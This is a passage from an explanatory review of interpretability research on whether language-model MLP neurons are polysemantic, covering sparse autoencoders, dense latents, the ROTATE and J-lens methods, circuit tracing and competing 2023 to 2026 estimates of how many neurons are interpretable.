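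When an SAE separates two features, such as countries and occupations, the layer's activations must already distinguish them. This rules out one kind of mixture, in which the model has discarded the difference between the features. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally likely features, A to D, each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must spread its prediction evenly over three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the prediction is always split evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, which no SAE could split into A and B because it has the same value for both.

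### Latents that stay mixed

Some latents are no less polysemantic than the neurons they replace. Udell's lists included several that combine places with people. Of the five latents from Cunningham and colleagues mentioned above, the highest-scoring one responds to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. Bricken and colleagues suspect that some polysemanticity remains in their latents' weaker activations.

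Claflin (2026) argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that the mixing persists because models also represent how features combine. On this view, a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing something like "fashionable". Claflin trained an SAE together with a component that models interactions between latents, which reduced reconstruction error by 41%. This only weakly supports the idea, because most of the improvement came from the component's linear part, which doesn't represent interactions.

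A dictionary can also fail in ways that checking latents one at a time would miss. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes five requirements for the dictionary as a whole. The latents should cover everything in the activations without duplicating one another, each latent should have one meaning and be in use, and only a few should be active on any input.

In most SAEs, some latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and their top-token lists are often uninterpretable. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense latents are an artifact of the SAE. They took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions its dense latents used from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary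 latents, dense latents still appeared. The density therefore comes from particular directions in the residual stream, although this doesn't show that every dense latent has a clear meaning.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be either positive or negative.

Sun and colleagues found roles for some of these latents that would be hard to see in a token list:

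- **Position.** Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the text.
- **First letters.** One latent, active on 16% of tokens, mainly affects the scores of tokens that begin with T. The tokens that activate it need have nothing visible in common.
- **Confidence.** One pair closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing it changes that uncertainty.
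- **Current topic.** Some pairs seem to mark whichever topic is active in a particular text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

The topic latents are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a latent has a fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along one side of a pair while it wrote a continuation, and a judge model decided which side's examples the result resembled. For the eleven pairs on which this worked best, 2% to 5% of the judgements were "unclear" when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A list of examples drawn from many texts would make such a latent look highly polysemantic, though its role might be the same each time. The researchers can't rule out that it has a general meaning that is just hard to put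 into words.

### Splitting a neuron's weights

An SAE needs activations from a large amount of text, but ROTATE, a method from Avrahamy and colleagues, splits a neuron using only the model's weights. It relies on the observation that a neuron with a single clear meaning tends to affect a few tokens strongly and most tokens hardly at all, which gives its vocabulary scores high kurtosis. Among neurons in Llama-2 7B that earlier work had linked to a specific concept, the median neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in the same layers.

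ROTATE takes one of the neuron's weight vectors, w, and looks for nearby vectors whose scores have high kurtosis:

1. Start from a random reflection R, which changes the direction of w but not its length, and compute v = Rw.
2. Multiply v by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token.
3. Adjust R to reduce the loss −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first part rewards heavy-tailed scores, and the second keeps v close to w.
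4. Save the resulting v, which the researchers call a vocabulary channel.
5. Hide the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search finds something else, and repeat up to 50 times.

In Gemma-2 2B, neuron 9005 of layer 18 has one channel for "negative" and another for "until". These channels fit the neuron's behavior on real text, where it takes positive values on code and formal writing about positive and negative quantities, and negative values on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817".

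Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels for faithfulness and completeness. To test faithfulness, they had a language model write sentences that matched a channel's description and sentences that didn't. The channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more. To test completeness, they showed a judge a text that activated the neuron, and the judge had to pick the relevant channel's description out of five. The comparison method used the 15 latents of an existing SAE that best matched the neuron's weights, and the table shows the better of its two versions.

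| | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Faithfulness, SAE latents | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Faithfulness, random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Completeness, SAE latents | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Completeness, guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

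ROTATE outperformed the SAEs in every layer, but those SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose single neurons. An SAE trained on the MLP's activations might have been a stronger baseline.

The researchers also removed one channel at a time from a neuron's input weights. The neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on texts assigned to that channel but hardly changed on other texts. The fall is partly expected, because they assigned each text to the channel that matched it best. The result on other texts is more informative, because it shows that the channels cover different parts of the neuron's behaviour. Four runs from different random starting points also found nearly the same channels.

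These results don't show that a neuron has 50 meanings, because the researchers set the number of searches in advance, much as others set the size of a dictionary. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens also has so many directions that a search could probably rebuild almost any vector from readable parts. In a sample of Gemma neurons, the typical top token of a channel ranked about 122,000th in the neuron's own scores, close to the 128,000th expected for a token picked at random. The faithfulness test is therefore essential, and about half of the channels in Gemma failed it.

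ROTATE can find only meanings that show up as groups of tokens, so it would miss a neuron's role in tracking position or adjusting the model's confidence. Sun and colleagues found both of these roles, among others, in dense latents.

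## What mixed neurons do to the output, and how many there are

A list of the inputs that activate a neuron doesn't show how the neuron affects the model's predictions. The effect may be simple and the same every time even when the inputs are unrelated, and it may be one that nobody would guess from the list even when the inputs are closely related. The 2026 dispute over how many neurons are polysemantic is partly about whether to measure the inputs or the effects.

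### One vector, many contexts

An MLP neuron with activation h adds h times its output vector w to the residual stream. Training fixes w, so the text can change only h. If a later part of the model reads the stream along a direction v, then, leaving aside the rescaling step, the neuron changes that reading by

h (w · v).

Suppose w · v is 2 for the score of "John" and 0.5 for the score of "Portugal". An activation of h = 3 raises the two scores by 6 and 1.5, and h = 1 raises them by 2 and 0.5. The ratio is always four to one, so the neuron can't promote "John" in one text and "Portugal" in another by this direct route. A larger h raises both scores more, and a negative h lowers both.

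A mixed neuron's effect still depends on context, because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a later neuron fires only when its input exceeds 5, and the mixed neuron contributes 3. The later neuron fires if other neurons contribute another 3, but not if they contribute nothing. The same output vector can therefore play a part in several computations.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In their description, the context determines whether and how strongly the neuron fires, and the neuron then adds a vector that always points in the same direction.

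The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website about the model Qwen3-8B, shows what neurons' output vectors do without the inputs that normally trigger them. It records how the model answered "Who are you?" when the output vector of each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was added or subtracted, one at a time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model presented itself as someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when the output vector of neuron 271 in layer 7 was added.

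The added vector was large, between 0.5 and 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector, and the results come from a single prompt. Random vectors of the same length might also produce strange personas, so a reply like this is weak evidence about what the neuron does when it fires normally.

### Reading an output vector with the J-lens

The projections described earlier multiply w by the unembedding matrix and ignore whatever later layers do. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds an estimate of their average effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes how to compute it for a given layer:

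1. Run the model over a thousand prompts.
2. Compute how a tiny change in the stream at that layer would change the final stream, at the same token and at later ones. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
3. Average these matrices over tokens and prompts to get a single matrix J.

Applied to a neuron's output vector, the lens gives a score for every token in the vocabulary,

z = U J w,

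where U is the unembedding. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some tokens also contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. Their improved version groups the activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts.

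Shone and Dunlap applied the J-lens to neurons and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. Their main example is the "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is used for both the password cracker and the Gospel author of that name. Many earlier studies used automated descriptions of the texts that activate a neuron, but the description for this one doesn't mention John.

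A list of this neuron's most positive values would also be unhelpful. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. The listed values would probably be weak activations with the gate nearly closed.

### Why mixed inputs can have one effect

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This seems hard to reconcile with the many mixed lists in earlier studies, including some for neurons in the same family of models. *NeuronScope*, for example, counted between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B.

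But a neuron can fire on many kinds of input and still have a single effect on the output. A neuron that promotes the possessive ending "'s" could fire on every token in the invented list at the start, from "Portugal" to "Marcus", since "'s" can follow any of them. A reader would see a mix of countries, states, occupations and first names.

A neuron can also have one effect when its value is positive and another when it is negative. The Gemma neuron with one vocabulary channel for "negative" and another for "until" takes positive values in one kind of text and negative values in another, so its two effects don't occur at the same time.

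The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not the share of neurons that are polysemantic. A neuron could contribute one concept at a time and still respond to several unrelated groups, so the two results don't conflict. The "John" neuron's inputs make it polysemantic by the definition used so far, but its output is monosemantic.

The measure may also make neurons' effects look somewhat more unified than they are. The hacking tool and the evangelist share only a name, but a lens that reads out tokens treats them as one concept. It would do the same with a neuron that promoted "Georgia" in texts about both the country and the state. Effects that don't correspond to a word are even harder to see. Some dense SAE latents track position or adjust the model's confidence, and a neuron that promoted "John" while also changing the model's confidence might appear to have a single effect.

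Other researchers at Anthropic describe neurons quite differently. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) states that each neuron's activation contributes to multiple features in a way that depends on context. The paper gives this as background to its study of a one-layer model, not as a competing measurement, and it may be compatible with the 1%. In a stream with overlapping directions, almost any output vector will overlap slightly with the directions that many later units read, whereas a sorted J-lens readout highlights the strongest effects.

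Many of those slight overlaps may do nothing useful. Turner and colleagues study interference weights, their term for connections between interpretable parts of a model that are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. Earlier, Anthropic researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Someone who looked only at the weights might attribute dozens of functions to a neuron that it never performs.

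Shone and Dunlap also looked at two other common reasons for avoiding neurons. The first is that a direction's meaning may change from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, which would be unexpected if models stored facts in arbitrary combinations of neurons.

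Their second paper has some evidence that neurons are readable enough to be useful. A person or an AI agent can choose neurons without any training, by looking at what activates them and what they promote. Neurons chosen this way usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

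### From Dallas to Austin in a few neurons

Another way to find out what a neuron does is to trace its part in a particular prediction. Arora and colleagues, whose work on verb agreement came up earlier, look for circuits, meaning small sets of units that account for a behaviour. They judge a circuit by two tests:

- **Faithfulness.** Set every unit outside the circuit to its average value. The model's preference for the right answer should survive.
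- **Completeness.** Set only the units in the circuit to their averages. The preference should disappear.

Faithfulness is

(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none),

where m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, and m_none is the value when every unit is at its average. If the full model prefers "have" to "has" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8, and the model with everything averaged by 0, faithfulness is 0.95.

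To choose the neurons, they estimated each one's effect by multiplying its activation (or the change in its activation between two versions of a sentence) by the slope of m with respect to that activation. They calculated the slope on a copy of the model in which each nonlinear step is replaced by a fixed multiplication that gives the same result on that input. They then tested the circuit on the original model. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores on both tests, which is close to the number of SAE latents required. An older way of estimating effects had made neurons look somewhat less sparse than latents, so part of the apparent advantage of SAEs came from the estimation method.

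They then turned to questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model has to work out that Dallas is in Texas, which the question never mentions, and that the capital of Texas is Austin. For this question, the method found 257 neurons with large effects in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier work had found the same six groups in a different model, using trained features instead of neurons.

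To check the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of a different state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

They also scaled the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions in their dataset. On most questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". A neuron that mattered only in combination with many others could hardly have such a strong and consistent effect on its own.

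The labels may be unreliable. One of the two "Dallas" neurons has a description that is mainly about Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is described as responding to words ending in "un". Either those descriptions are poor or the neurons have other roles in other texts. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and the six groups don't explain the other 234 neurons with large effects.

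A small circuit also doesn't require monosemantic neurons. The "un" neuron could help produce "Austin" here and do something unrelated in a text about guns. Circuit tracing follows one computation at a time, so it would show a clear role for the neuron in each case. It does establish that a few hundred neurons can perform a computation that people had expected to be distributed across the whole layer.

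### From a median of zero to 90%

Estimates of how many neurons are interpretable have changed enormously in three years.

| Source | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | A one-layer model | One person's rating of each neuron, out of 14 | Median of 0 |
| OpenAI's automated interpretability project (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that count as interpretable by the most generous measure | About 1.7% |
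| Cammarata (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

A rating of 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. Cammarata started the OpenAI project, so he is revising his own earlier figure as well as other people's.

A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He describes these audits as preliminary and warns against treating the figures as precise. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

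If the same proportions held in Qwen3-8B, about 18,000 to 35,000 of its 884,736 poles would not be understood.

The count also depends on whether the unit is a pole or a neuron. If 90% of poles are clean, meaning they have one main function, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles are clean in only 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons could still have two unrelated functions, one for each sign. The pole is the right unit for a top-token list, which shows only one end of the range, but the whole neuron matters to someone who wants to switch it off.

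### Rereading the vision evidence

Cammarata thinks researchers took polysemanticity for granted because of a few misread examples from InceptionV1. One was the cat-and-car neuron, which he now thinks detects V shapes. Another was a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature in one layer appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons in the next.

*Zoom In* presented this circuit as an example of superposition. On that reading, the network had run short of neurons and stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that the later layers don't read that combination. This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, because storing a feature in overlapping directions helps a network only if something reads it back out. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows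 of no other published example.

InceptionV1's last layer was the other reason for pessimism, since almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. Later design changes meant to help deep layers learn also made those layers easier to interpret. When he retrained the network with such changes, at the same size and on the same data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

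If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have remained, because neither the number of neurons nor the variety of the photographs had changed. This is a good argument about this layer, but it may not extend to language models. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into about a thousand classes and has about a thousand neurons in its last layer, so it never had much of a shortage there. A language model handles far more names, phrases and facts than a layer has neurons.

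*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025), however, finds that in AlexNet, another early image classifier, explanations based on neurons are less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the main directions along which activations vary. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reply that it has the same kind of architectural problems. Repeating the comparison on his improved networks would be a fairer test of his claim.

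### Most of the effect comes from strong activations

Tigges and colleagues give the more technical case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested how much weak activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, which makes perplexity about 6% higher. That is a small increase for removing so many activations. Neurons tend to look messiest at low activations, so if those activations hardly affect the loss, much of the mess in mixed lists may not matter either.

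The weak activations could still be important in a small share of texts, such as long chains of reasoning or rare languages, while hardly affecting the average loss.

They then asked how many roles each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons caused a given activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar traces into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of the effect. Neurons with several modes had few enough to describe.

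One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare tornado mode. Both words end in "-ado", and Colorado has tornadoes. Either link could explain how a neuron for one came to respond to the other, in line with Cammarata's idea of recursive generalization, but such links are easy to find once one knows what the neuron responds to.

This neuron also shows how easily researchers can miss a second role when they count polysemantic neurons. Suppose tornadoes make up 2% of its strong activations, an illustrative figure, and the same share of its very strongest. A list of its top twenty tokens would then contain no tornadoes 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), so a researcher using that list would usually call the neuron monosemantic, even though someone with a longer list would call it polysemantic.

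Finally, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Switch the neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description | Repairs 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
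| Write new text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

These results are much better than those automated descriptions achieved in 2023. The second test is the most convincing because it checks the neuron's behaviour token by token and measures the effect on the model.

The other two tests are less sensitive to mixtures. Random text is easy to tell apart from text about Colorado, and a vaguer description such as "western US states" might do nearly as well. If half of the test passages activate the neuron and 2% of those are about tornadoes, leaving tornadoes out of the description lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. The test that involves writing text to activate the neuron is close to the clarity test in *FADE*, which a description can pass while missing half of what the neuron responds to.

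Tigges and colleagues claim that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions that a short description can capture. They still call some neurons genuinely polysemantic. A neuron with two unrelated but well-described modes would support their claim and also be polysemantic under the ordinary definition.

### What moves the numbers

Differences between the models probably explain some of the gap between 1.7% and 90%. The 2023 figures come from a one-layer model and GPT-2 XL, while the 2026 figures come from much larger models with gated neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model represent more features while keeping its activations sparse, and that mixture-of-experts designs enforce sparsity directly. Cammarata reports that ordinary and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar in his audits. Running the 2026 audit on GPT-2 XL would separate the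 effect of the model from the effect of better tools.

The **activation range** matters at least as much. Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range, while the higher of Cammarata's figures, 97%, covers only strong activations. In his examples, neurons respond weakly mostly to related things. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. But in the vision study that divided activations into ranges, far more units looked polysemantic than in the earlier study of top activations alone.

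Researchers can also define a "strong" activation in two ways, either as one in the top few percent or as one above some fraction of the neuron's maximum. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, but only 1% of its activations exceed 1. Taking the top 1% includes values just above 1, while taking everything above half the maximum starts at 5. The same neuron can look much less mixed under the second definition. Cammarata is somewhat against a standard cut-off for all neurons and prefers to rely on each neuron's own range, which is reasonable for understanding a neuron but makes percentages hard to compare.

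Whether a neuron like the Colorado neuron has one job or two depends on the threshold for counting a second job. It has one if a group must account for 5% of strong activations to count, and two if any recurring group counts.

The definition of "one job" is a matter of judgement. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which one person would count as one thing and another as two. He argues that this choice matters little and that why things share a neuron matters much more.

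*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) gives a more systematic account of the disagreement. It distinguishes five tests that researchers use to call a unit monosemantic:

- The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can usefully split it into smaller parts.

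A unit can pass one test and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, arguably fails the first and passes the fourth. The paper argues that only the last two tests define monosemanticity, and that the others are either inconclusive evidence for it or properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. By that standard, a list of top tokens cannot settle whether a neuron is polysemantic. A definition based on causal roles is difficult to apply, though, because people still have to decide when two roles are the same.

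### Objections to "already clean"

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) tried to reproduce it in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needs on each token to stay within that limit, instead of fixing the share of neurons to keep.

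| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as model size increased in each of these families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

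Both sides can find support in this. The falling share means a typical neuron in a larger model is more selective, as Cammarata would expect, but the rising number means a complete account of a single prediction must cover more neurons, up to hundreds of thousands. Neither figure measures how many unrelated things each neuron does, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

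The replication also found that the original figure depends on which neurons one counts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. Counting the shared expert as well, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough.

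The router can also make neurons look more selective. A neuron that would respond to both countries and occupations will look like a country neuron if the router never sends it an occupation. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with *k*-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. That selectivity is still real, since the model does sort its tokens before the neurons see them, but results for experts may not carry over to ordinary MLPs. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

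A different objection concerns the text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people want to interpret models largely in order to anticipate surprising behaviour, so explanations that work on familiar text are not enough. The post asks which prompts and documents the results come from, and proposes several harder kinds:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself;
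- random words strung together;
- glitch tokens;
- system prompts and other documents that get special emphasis late in training;
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

This is a reasonable worry because the same units in BERT seemed to mean different things in different datasets. A neuron with one clear role in web pages might have another in jailbreaks. The post calls for tests of this but doesn't present any neuron that fails them.

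Others accept much of the evidence but doubt its importance. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. It also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally.

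Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Someone could label every neuron in a model correctly and still not know how 286,000 of them combine to produce one word. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons?

Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models at or close to full capacity probably compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She gives four reasons:

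1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
2. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
3. Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it gained.
4. VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into components, finds fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

The second reason fits the layout of a transformer, because the residual stream has to carry information from every earlier layer at once, while each MLP's activation vector is about four times as long and holds only that MLP's own results. The fourth reason is more indirect, because the number of components may depend on the method, much as the number of SAE latents depends on what the researcher chooses.

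On this view, we should expect both the mixed lists for residual coordinates and the clean results for neurons. The Pythia neurons that fire for many unrelated word pairs fit this view less well. Those neurons are in the early layers of small models, where *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found the strongest signs of superposition and where the J-lens is least reliable. Auditing the early layers of a model like Qwen3-32B, using rare phrases and names instead of common topics, would test the 90% figure more strictly than averaging over the whole network.
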